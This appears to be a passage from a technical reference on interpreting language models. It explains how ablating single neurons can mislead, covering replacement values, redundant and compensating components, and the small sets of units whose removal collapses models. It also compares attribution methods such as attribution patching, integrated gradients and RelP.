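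This calculation holds whether the cancelling parts have a purpose in the model or just result from how we divided the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz also show why learned directions often have larger effects than the whole state. Standard DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions that the rest of the state would normally oppose. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the method to match the effect the network itself produces.

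Neurons are perpendicular parts of a layer's activations, so the same addition rule applies to them. If copying one neuron's activation from another input changes the answer more than copying the whole layer's activations does, other neurons in the layer must be offsetting part of that change. Selecting the neurons with the largest effects from a ranking of thousands therefore also selects for neurons whose effects the rest of the layer may offset.

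### Dormant pathways and single neurons

Ablating one neuron can also activate something later in the network that is normally inactive, even though, unlike copying a learned direction, it doesn't mix the neuron with others in its layer. In the earlier example of a suppressed unit, zeroing a neuron with an activation of 0.2 turned on the unit, which stays off whenever that activation is above about 0.17.

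If the neuron's activation is sometimes 0 on real inputs, the later unit sometimes turns on, and preventing this is part of what the neuron does. If the activation never falls below 0.18 on real inputs, the later unit never turns on. The large effect then correctly measures what happens when we zero the neuron, but it doesn't describe anything that varies between real inputs.

### Changing the replacement value

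We can test a claim that a nearly inactive neuron has a large effect by changing the replacement value. We first record the neuron's activation at the same token position on many similar prompts. We then replace the activation with 0, with the neuron's average, and with values from across its normal range, running the model again each time.

One of these values should come from a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as "The parents" in place of "The parent", because an average over general text may be misleading. A neuron could average 3.0 because it is very active in computer code, yet be at 0.1 after both "The parent" and "The parents". Mean ablation would still change the answer, but the neuron's low activation couldn't indicate whether the subject is singular.

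| Result for a neuron with an activation near zero | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation has a large effect, and the neuron is often at 0 on similar prompts | The small activation itself matters on this input |
| Zero ablation has a large effect, but the neuron is never at 0 and its usual values have little effect | The model depends on a nearly constant contribution, or the ablation has activated something normally inactive |
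| Zero ablation has little effect, but the value from a matched prompt has a large one | The neuron's silence is a signal |
| Mean ablation has a large effect, but values from similar prompts do not | The average has inserted a signal that doesn't belong in this context |

A neuron can have an effect under two different replacement values, but the size and even the sign of the effect can differ. In the example of "The parent", zero ablation lowers the activation from 0.1 to 0 and changes the logit difference by −0.05, while mean ablation raises the activation to 3.0 and changes the logit difference by 1.45. Dividing each change in the logit difference by the change in activation gives −0.05 / −0.1 = 0.5 and 1.45 / 2.9 = 0.5. The logit difference is equally sensitive to the neuron in both cases, and the effects differ only because the replacement values differ from 0.1 by different amounts.

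If the ratios differ greatly, the output doesn't change linearly between the replacement values. Testing more values in between would show where its slope changes, and the recorded activations would show whether the neuron reaches that activation in normal use.

If a large effect appears with only one replacement value, the result may still be correct, but it supports a narrower claim. For the neuron after "The parent", it would be true that setting the neuron to its average changes the answer, but false that its small activation determines the answer.

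## Neurons that matter only when removed together

Ablating one neuron leaves all the others in place, so if another neuron supplies the same signal, the output hardly changes and the ablated neuron looks unimportant. If two neurons work only as a pair, ablating either one removes the pair's whole contribution, so each seems responsible for all of it.

Suppose that neurons A and B together raise a logit difference by 2. They could do this in three ways:

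| How A and B combine | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their contributions add up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both are necessary | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The interaction between them is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects fail to predict:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

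The joint effect minus the sum of the individual effects is 0 when the neurons' contributions add up, 2 when either neuron is enough and −2 when both are necessary. The joint effect is 2 in every case, but ablating the neurons one at a time and adding the results gives 2, 0 and 4. The Shapley value gives each neuron 1 in all three rows, so it doesn't distinguish them.

When both neurons are necessary, one of them can have a low activation and a large effect. Suppose a later unit multiplies A's activation by B's and adds the product to the logit difference. If A's activation is 0.1 and B's is 20, the product is 2, and zeroing A removes all of it. On a prompt where A's activation is still 0.1 but B's is 1, zeroing A removes only 0.1. Gated neurons can multiply signals from different neurons in this way, because they multiply a gate by a second sum, and different earlier neurons can drive each.

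### Redundant causes

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablation systematically misses redundant components because it relies on a particular idea of causation. This idea, which goes back to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, is that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. A standard counterexample is a case of overdetermination in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this test neither throw caused it to break.

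Something similar can happen when a later neuron is close to its upper limit. If two earlier neurons each add 3 to the input of a tanh neuron, its activation is tanh(6), or almost exactly 1. Removing one lowers it only to tanh(3), or about 0.995, but removing both lowers it to 0.

The two earlier neurons can represent different things. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a neuron that predicts country names. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a more varied set would show how they differ.

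Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's never hits the bottle, but would have if Suzy had not thrown. In a network, an active neuron might suppress a backup neuron, which takes over when someone ablates the first. The backup could be nearly inactive in the normal run, where ablating it would change nothing. Mueller says ordinary ablation would find the first neuron but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially, because ablation would miss both neurons if the backup compensated fully.

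Finding redundant neurons requires ablating them in sets, but there are far too many sets to try. A single layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 34 million pairs and nearly 190 trillion sets of four. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. But if either of two neurons is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating only one has no effect, so a search that starts with the largest individual effects gives neither priority. He also recommends raising the activations of inactive components to see whether the behaviour appears. This could reveal a backup, but it could also activate a pathway that plays no part in normal runs.

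Another remedy is to measure effects on a component inside the model instead of on the final output. Earlier researchers had found a component in Pythia 70M, a very small language model, that helps it continue sequences such as "1, 2, 3". Their analysis of the model's output did not show where this component got its information. Mueller instead measured effects on the component's activation and found a chain of earlier components that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. These components are directions that a separately trained network extracts from the activations, not single neurons, but the same method would work for neurons.

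Mueller thinks redundancy is common, partly because researchers can prune many parts of a trained network with little loss of performance, but he conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output in the same direction, their contributions usually add up, and ablating any one of them has a measurable effect. Researchers can still miss these components if they discard every effect below a threshold. Ten neurons with effects of 0.08 each would all fall below a threshold of 0.1, even though their joint effect is 0.8.

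### Compensation by later layers

*The Hydra Effect* provides better evidence for compensation after an ablation. It studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. It resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the original top answer changed.

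In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had in the normal run. Some later MLP layers, which lowered the score of the top answer in the normal run, lowered it less after the ablation.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing an attention layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. Nearly all of that compensation came from the MLP layers.

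Only the growth in attention resembles a backup taking over. An MLP layer that always cancels part of what earlier layers add will cancel less when they add less, even if the network has no spare copy of the missing information. The 70% therefore includes both redundancy and this reduced cancellation.

This model compensates even though it was trained without dropout. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes such compensation, because it trains a network to cope with missing parts. The researchers who studied this model conjecture that training may occasionally damage components by accident and so reward robustness.

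The 70% figure comes from ablating whole layers. It may not apply to a single neuron, because ablating one neuron changes much less of what later layers receive. If later layers do compensate for the loss of a low-activation neuron, the measured effect will usually be smaller than the neuron's contribution to the normal run, so compensation can't easily explain a surprisingly large effect.

### Small sets that cause collapse

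Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a language model useless. They began by running a 30-token Wikipedia passage through the model, once normally and 100 times with random noise added to the token embeddings. They scored each unit by the average change in its activation:

score = average of |activation without noise − activation with noise|

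They then zero-ablated the highest-scoring unit, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Because the ranking does not depend on each unit's individual effect, this search can find units that matter only when removed together.

They tested 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and needed between 3 and 45 units. Four of the results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, show how much the damage varied:

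| Model | Units removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although Qin and colleagues' abstract associates that figure with a 72-billion-parameter model. In the 72B model, perplexity rose about 2,200-fold. In Qwen2.5-32B, even removing 1,000 units raised it less than a hundredfold.

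A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 for Llama 3. A perplexity above a million therefore means the model gives the correct token much less probability than random guessing would. After the ablation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered simple questions with rows of backslashes. It and two other models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Random guessing would score above zero on the multiple-choice questions, so these zeros mean the models no longer gave usable answers, not that they had lost seven separate abilities.

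The search found the same units for any input longer than about ten tokens. Qin and colleagues tested this in one model with 16 texts in five languages. When the units found in one model were removed from closely related models with different further training, those models also collapsed.

They then removed every possible subset of the four units in two small models. Here are the ranges of perplexity they measured:

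| Units removed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so comparing changes in loss is fairer. In the 1B model, removing any one of the four units alone raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.03, and the four increases add up to 0.09. Removing all four together raises it by 11.4, more than a hundred times that sum.

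Qin and colleagues found that the model still works when any one of the four units remains. This is nearly the opposite of what should happen if, as they suggest, the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends critically on the others, because removing any one of them should then break the circuit. The result is much closer to the case of the two rocks, and it may be the kind of example that Mueller said was missing. It could also be preemption, if the remaining units become more active as others are removed. Measuring their activations after each partial ablation would distinguish the two.

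The redundancy isn't perfect, because perplexity rises a little with each removal. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 with one unit removed and had already fallen to 0.46 with two removed, before collapsing to 0.000005 with three.

The subset tests show that all four units in these two models are necessary. We can't assume the same of the 45 units in Qwen2.5-32B, because the search takes units from the top of a ranking and some of the first 44 may be unnecessary.

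### What these researchers count as a neuron

Most of the critical units are in the down-projection, the matrix of output weights for all the neurons in an MLP layer. Qin and colleagues also discuss "neurons" in the gate projection and the up-projection, which compute a gated neuron's two weighted sums. They seem to count each output of each matrix as a neuron.

On that reading, a critical unit is one coordinate of the MLP layer's output. In Llama-3.2-1B, each coordinate is a sum over 8,192 neurons in the usual sense. Zeroing a coordinate removes everything those neurons add to one dimension of the residual stream, so it is not a single-neuron ablation as this reference uses the term.

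Their totals are also hard to interpret. They report that four units make up 6.43 × 10⁻⁸ of all the units in Llama-3.2-1B, which implies about 62 million units, but the model has only 131,072 MLP neurons (16 layers of 8,192). They give more than 1.1 billion neurons for Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 2.4 million MLP neurons. They don't explain how they got these totals. The small sets are remarkable whatever the total is, but we can't read "3 out of 1.1 billion" as a fraction of ordinary neurons.

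### Massive activations and super weights

The collapse resembles what happens when researchers remove a few exceptionally large values from the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer). These values are coordinates of the stream, not activations of MLP neurons.

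In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation reaches about 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. A short input produces at most four massive activations among roughly 40,000. They always appear in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They emerge in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

Sun and colleagues changed these values at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

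| Replacement | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Zero | infinite | 5,729 |
| Their average over 100 passages | 5.47 | 4.88 |

Zeroing the same number of values of about median size did no harm. The model therefore depends heavily on the massive values, but not on how they vary between inputs. Sun and colleagues compare these values to bias terms, the constants that many networks add at each layer. They also found that attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens where the massive values appear.

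Some units may matter only together because of how massive activations form. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they appear within a single layer in LLaMA2-7B but build up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT. If several layers contribute to the same massive activation, removing one contribution may leave it large enough for the model to keep working.

Yu and colleagues (2025) traced large values of this kind to individual parameters, which they called super weights. A weight in the down-projection multiplies one neuron's activation and adds the result to one dimension of the stream. If the activation is 500 and the weight is 3, the neuron adds 1,500 to that dimension. Zeroing any one of the weight, the neuron or the layer's output in that dimension would remove this contribution.

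In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated part of this work. They zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen by size and found no measurable effect.

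They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they used different selection methods for the two groups, so the second group may have super weights that a search for large weights missed. The result does show a large weight is not necessarily a super weight. In OLMo-1B, nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in each of 1,000 text samples, so the same few weights matter across very different inputs.

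In slides for ICLR 2026, Qin and colleagues connect their critical units with super weights. Both occur mainly in the down-projection, and removing either can make the model collapse on almost any text. But Qin and colleagues do not show that their units produce the same large values as super weights.

### Whether the critical units are quiet

Qin and colleagues do not report how active their units are, but most of the indirect evidence suggests that the activations are large. A small set of units whose joint removal destroyed a model would be an example of low activation and large effect only if the units were nearly inactive.

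Their score favours large activations because it uses the absolute change under noise. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the largest value averages 2,557 across inputs with a standard deviation of 141, while a value of median size averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest value varies far less relative to its average, but its standard deviation is hundreds of times greater. A unit with low activation on normal text could still get a high score if the noise made it very active, but not if it stayed near zero under noise as well.

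Qin and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the critical units by different factors instead of removing them. These are the resulting perplexities for two models:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the signs changes each activation by twice as much as zeroing it, but does far less damage. The models' performance seems to depend more on these activations being far from zero than on their sign. We would expect this if large activations worked mainly through their size, for instance by increasing the divisor in a normalisation layer. But the test only scales activations relative to their original values, so it doesn't measure how large they are.

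Qin and colleagues argue that their units are not "scale outliers", because the collapse was almost identical when they stored numbers with 16, 32 or 64 bits. This rules out rounding errors as the cause, but it doesn't rule out very large activations, which are just as large in a more precise format. Even 16-bit numbers can represent values up to about 65,000, well above the roughly 15,000 that Sun and colleagues observed in LLaMA2-70B.

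They also report that masking the units changed a measure of RMSNorm by exactly zero in every layer, in models whose perplexity had risen by a factor of tens of thousands. This would be very surprising if the measure were the divisor itself. The measure may instead be a quantity that normalisation keeps constant, in which case the result would be little evidence of whether the divisor changed.

The strongest evidence that the critical units are not simply those with the largest activations comes from Qin and colleagues' comparison of ways to rank units. They removed up to 1,000 units in order of activation magnitude, largest first, from three models of about 70 billion parameters, and perplexity rose only modestly.

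It might not have done so if the ranking averaged over many tokens. A value of 2,622 at one token in a passage of 4,096 adds 0.64 to the average, which is about the size of an ordinary value in the top tenth in LLaMA2-7B. A ranking that kept the sign would put large negative values last, and both massive values in LLaMA2-13B are negative. Qin and colleagues don't describe the ranking in enough detail to rule out either possibility.

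Recording the critical units' activations at each token would show whether they are low. To test whether the units act as constants, one could replace each unit's activation with its average for the same kind of token. If perplexity stayed normal, the collapse would be another case of a model depending on a fixed contribution, as with massive activations.

### The same kind of collapse in vision-language models

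Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for critical neurons in two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Both have about 7 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by a score that combines activation a with the gradient g of the loss with respect to it:

score = average of |g|^α × |a|

With α = 1, this is the size of the effect that the first-order rule predicts for zero ablation. With α = 0, the gradient drops out and only the size of the activation matters. They used α = 1 for InstructBLIP and α = 0 for LLaVA.

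They then masked neurons in the gate projection in order of score, which zero-ablates them in the usual sense. In LLaVA, masking five neurons caused a collapse for all ten kinds of object they tested. On pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 8,800, and the model produced only end-of-response tokens. They report collapses after masking as few as four neurons.

In InstructBLIP, they had to mask between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object, and perplexity rose much less. But they ranked its neurons differently, so InstructBLIP isn't necessarily more robust. Ranking them by activation size alone might have produced a much smaller set.

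In both models, ablating neurons in the language component caused the collapse, whereas ablating the vision components only made the models worse at understanding images. The descriptions deteriorated first, and then the output suddenly became meaningless. This sudden change resembles the threshold that Qin and colleagues found, although removing neurons cumulatively doesn't show whether the earlier ones were necessary for the final collapse.

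The LLaVA neurons are not low-activation cases, since Lu and colleagues chose them for having the largest activations. Because this ranking worked for them, the failure of a ranking by magnitude to find Qin and colleagues' units is weaker evidence that those units aren't large.

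## Finding these neurons with attribution scores

We need a candidate neuron before we can test it with several replacement values or together with other neurons. Finding one by ablation alone is slow because it takes a separate run of the model for every neuron at every token position. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. At ten runs per second, ablating each once would take more than eight years.

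Gradients take much less computation because the slopes for all the neurons share most of their calculation. A backward pass starts from the output measure m and works back through the layers. At each layer it finds the gradient g, and each neuron's sensitivity is w_out · g. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore give the activation and sensitivity of every neuron at every position.

An attribution score uses these numbers to estimate each neuron's effect. Researchers can then ablate only the neurons with the highest scores, a step that Kramár and colleagues call verification. Verification exposes scores that are too high, but it can't detect a neuron whose effect is so underestimated that it is never ablated. We therefore care most about which low-activation neurons a score misses.

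### Scores from a single gradient

The table below compares the simplest scores for four invented neurons. The loud neuron and the sensitive neuron are A and B from the first-order rule example. The silent neuron has an activation of 0.1 after "The parent" and 3.0 after "The parents". The suppressing neuron keeps a later ReLU unit switched off, as in the earlier example.

| Neuron | Activation | Activation on a matched prompt | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Difference × gradient | Effect of zeroing |
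|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Silent | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0.05 |
| Suppressing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Ranking neurons by activation alone puts the most active ones first and misses those with low activation, however large their effect. It also did badly in a test by Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*. They chose about 13 to 15 neurons per question in Llama-2-7B and changed their values, then divided the average change in the probability of the right answer on related questions by the change on unrelated ones. For the most active neurons, this ratio was between 1.0 and 1.1, so changing them affected related and unrelated questions about equally. Random neurons gave ratios between 0.55 and 2.0. However,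 the ratio measures how specific an effect is, so neurons with a huge effect on every question would also get 1.

Ranking neurons by gradient alone finds the sensitive neuron but ignores how far an ablation would move the activation. A neuron with a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0 would rank just as high, although zeroing it would change nothing. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of a gated neuron's weights.

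Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes this dependence on scale. Activation × gradient is the first-order rule with a replacement value of 0, so it is correct for any neuron whose effect is linear, including the sensitive one. It correctly gives the silent neuron a low score, since zeroing that neuron barely changes the output. It misses the suppressing neuron because the gradient at that neuron's current activation is zero.

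To find the silent neuron, we need a score that uses its activation on the matched prompt, a′:

score = (a − a′) × s

This is attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues abbreviate to AtP. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. The silent neuron now has the largest score, but the suppressing neuron still scores zero. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts also scores zero, even if the model would perform far worse without its constant contribution.

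Averaging scores over many pairs of prompts can also hide a neuron's effect, because the neuron may raise m on some prompts and lower it on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the scores. Even so, a neuron with an effect of 3 on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest has an average score of only 0.03.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, a method from research on image classifiers, replaces the single slope with an average. It moves the activation from a′ to a in small steps and measures the slope at each one:

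score = (a − a′) × average slope between a′ and a

With ten steps from zero, the method finds the suppressing neuron. The later unit is on for the first eight steps, where the slope is 18, and off for the last two, where the slope is 0. The average slope is 14.4, so the score is 0.2 × 14.4 = 2.88, close to the true effect of 3.

If only one neuron moves and the steps are small enough, the score equals the effect of ablation, because adding up a curve's slope gives its total change. But ten backward passes for one neuron take more compute than ablating it, so the method saves time only if many neurons move together. Each neuron's score is then its share of their joint effect. In the earlier example of two neurons that each add 3 to the input of a tanh neuron, moving both from zero together gives each a score of 0.5, whereas ablating either alone lowers the output by only 0.005. Moving neurons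 together can therefore find redundant neurons, but anyone who checked them by ablating one at a time would wrongly discard them.

Integrated gradients still needs a lot of compute in large models. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

Conductance moves the model's input instead of the neuron. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from an input with no information, such as a black image, and change it gradually into the real one. For each neuron they add up

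conductance = sum over steps of (sensitivity × change in activation)

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the output, which is useful for dividing up credit but makes conductance poorly suited to finding neurons with low activation and large effect. A neuron that stays at 0.2 throughout, with a sensitivity of 5, has a conductance of 0, even though zeroing it has an effect of 1. Now suppose a neuron rises to 2 while its sensitivity is 1, then falls to 0.1 while its sensitivity is 0.2. Its conductance is 2 × 1 − 1.9 × 0.2 = 1.62, but zeroing it on the real input has an effect of only 0.02.

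### An early comparison with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared these scores with ablation in an early test on an image classifier. They scored its filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of an image. For each of 100 photographs, they ablated ten top-ranked filters one at a time and correlated the filters' attribution scores with the resulting drops in the predicted label's score. They separately trained small classifiers that could use only five filters chosen by each method. Another method, internal influence, averages only the gradient along the path that conductance uses.

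| Score | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with five chosen filters |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 56.9% |

Activation × gradient came closest to ablation, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours it, because ablating one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient with a larger step. Conductance did better in the test with classifiers. Activation did worst in both tests, which fits the later result from Llama-2-7B. But the correlations cover only filters near the top of a ranking, so they don't show whether a score had placed influential filters near the bottom.

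### How attribution patching misses neurons

Kramár and colleagues looked for such misses directly, by measuring true effects in Pythia models and comparing the rankings. They found two common causes.

One is the saturation described earlier, where a component feeds into a flat part of a nonlinear function. To correct for this in the inputs to attention, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. For neurons, they measure the slope with respect to the activation, not the pre-activation. This keeps the neuron's own nonlinearity out of the estimate, but flat regions in later layers can still hide an effect.

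The other is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose the direct effect is 3.0 and the indirect effect is −2.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient gives −2.98 for the indirect effect, an error of less than 3%, the estimated total is 0.02, a fifth of the true value. That error would hardly matter for either effect alone, but it is enough to push the neuron far down the ranking.

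The remedy, GradDrop, estimates the effect once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the neuron's whole indirect effect passes through layer 20. Blocking layer 20 gives an estimate of 3.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.02. The score is (3.0 + 30 × 0.02) / 31 ≈ 0.12, six times the original estimate. It is close to the true effect only by coincidence. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer.

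The test used neurons in Pythia-12B and a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country. Two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected are the units mentioned earlier, whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77, so those two fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect to cancel, so two indirect routes may have offset each other.

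AtP* combines the two remedies. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts. For neurons across many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching, because cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompt and tends to average out.

They also offer a gradient-free check for the neurons that remain after the top scorers are set aside. It repeatedly replaces the activations of a new random set of about 1% of these neurons, then compares the average effect of the sets that include a given neuron with that of the sets that don't. The difference estimates that neuron's effect, and with enough samples it gives an upper limit on the effect of any neuron the scores have missed. The check could expose a suppressing neuron, but its estimate also includes interactions with the other neurons in each set.

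### RelP and its frozen nonlinearities

*RelP* (2025) takes its name from relevance patching, a method that changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. The forward pass stays the same, so the activations are the model's real ones. Arora and colleagues give these rules for Llama 3:

| Step | Normal calculation | What the backward pass holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Divide the vector by its root mean square | The divisor |
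| SiLU | Multiply z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z | That number |
| Attention | Add up information from other tokens, using attention weights | The attention weights |

The score is again (a − a′) × slope, but the slope comes from this altered backward pass. When the baseline a′ is zero, the score is a × slope.

This can help with SiLU, which is at its lowest point when the pre-activation is −1.28. The true slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient assigns no attribution to anything that feeds into it. RelP uses 0.2175 as the slope. Multiplying this by −1.28 gives −0.278, which is exactly SiLU's output at that point and so the amount that would be removed if the pre-activation went to 0. RelP can be less accurate for smaller changes. If the pre-activation rises by 0.5, the output rises by 0.03, but RelP predicts 0.11.

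If the later unit in the suppression example used SiLU instead of ReLU, zeroing the quiet neuron would have an effect of 3.07. Activation × gradient gives −0.33, which has the wrong sign because SiLU's output falls slightly as its input rises from −2. RelP gives 0.43, which has the right sign but is a seventh of the true size. With ReLU, RelP's slope is also zero, so the neuron's score would be zero.

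Gated neurons multiply two factors, so they need one more rule. Suppose an earlier neuron supplies all of both factors, and their product contributes 2 to the logit difference. Zeroing the earlier neuron removes 2, but its ordinary gradient score is 4, because the score counts 2 through each factor. The half rule corrects the score to 2 by halving the gradient at every such multiplication. If the earlier neuron supplies only one of the factors, however, the ordinary score is already correct, and the half rule wrongly halves it. If a neuron acts through two gates in a row and affects only one factor at each, its score would be a quarter of the correct value.

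RelP also ignores some of the routes by which a neuron affects the output. It holds the attention weights fixed, so a neuron gets no credit for changing which token a head attends to. It also holds the normalisation divisor fixed, so an entropy neuron in the last layer scores close to zero, as it does under direct logit attribution. Kramár and colleagues analysed the fixed divisor separately, in a toy model containing only a normalisation step, and found that it usually makes the estimate worse when the replacement changes the residual stream only slightly, as with a single neuron. If RelP improves the scores of neurons, its other rules are probably the reason.

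### Recent tests of attribution methods

RelP seems to improve scores overall. *RelP* compares the method with attribution patching on 100 prompts in each of eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. It reports that RelP's scores agree more closely with the true effects, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of whole MLP layers. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, it beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. They also report that it was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

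But the agreement tests evaluate only the set of neurons that a method ranks highest. A method can do well on these tests and still miss a low-activation neuron that matters on only a few prompts, or one whose absence other neurons compensate for.

Other recent work tries to repair ordinary gradient scores. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the next term in the approximation by the size of the first-order estimate. A small ratio means the estimate is probably sound. Both numbers are zero for a suppressing neuron. Zhang and Wang flag any component with an estimate of zero, but this includes every neuron that has no effect, and the correction they then apply adds zero to the suppressing neuron's score. A version that recalculates the slopes at several points between a and a′ could find the neuron. It reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the gain may be much smaller for neurons'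 activations, where the simpler correction reduced the error by only a few per cent.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) has the newest results for MLP neurons. It ablates 256 neurons per layer, some sampled from across the range of scores and the rest chosen for their high scores. Because the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign, it adds the median error of the sampled neurons to the score of every neuron it hasn't ablated. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with spending the same time ablating only the highest-scoring neurons.

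The improvement helps estimate typical effects but does little to reveal an unusual neuron. If the median error is 0.01, scores of 0.05 and 0.02 become 0.06 and 0.03, so their order doesn't change. A suppressing neuron with a score of 0 would be found only if the sample happened to include it. Even if all 256 ablations were random, the chance of including it would be below 2% in a layer of 14,336 neurons, the size in Llama 3.1 8B.

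### Influential neurons in a random network

A high score can still be less informative than it looks, even after it has been verified. Suppose a researcher has two prompts, one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the other for the capital of the state containing San Francisco. She ranks all the neurons by difference × gradient and copies the activations of the top 100 from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas one. The answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, while copying the activations of 100 random neurons has almost no effect.

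Sorting by estimated effect would find influential neurons even in a network with random weights, so finding them doesn't show that the model has a few specialised neurons for this task. Suppose a network has 300,000 neurons whose effects follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 logits. The 100 largest effects then average about 0.037, so together they shift the answer by 3.7 logits if their effects add up. A random 100 would typically shift it by about 0.1 in either direction. The selected neurons therefore have nearly 40 times the effect of the random ones, although they differ only in their place in the ranking.

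A comparison with random neurons shows that the score predicts effects, but not that training has produced special neurons. To test that, one could shuffle the trained weights within each matrix, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and repeat the search on the shuffled network. The shuffled network's logits may be on a different scale, so the two networks should be compared by the share of the total effect that comes from the top 100 neurons. A much larger share in the trained model would be evidence that training concentrated the effect.

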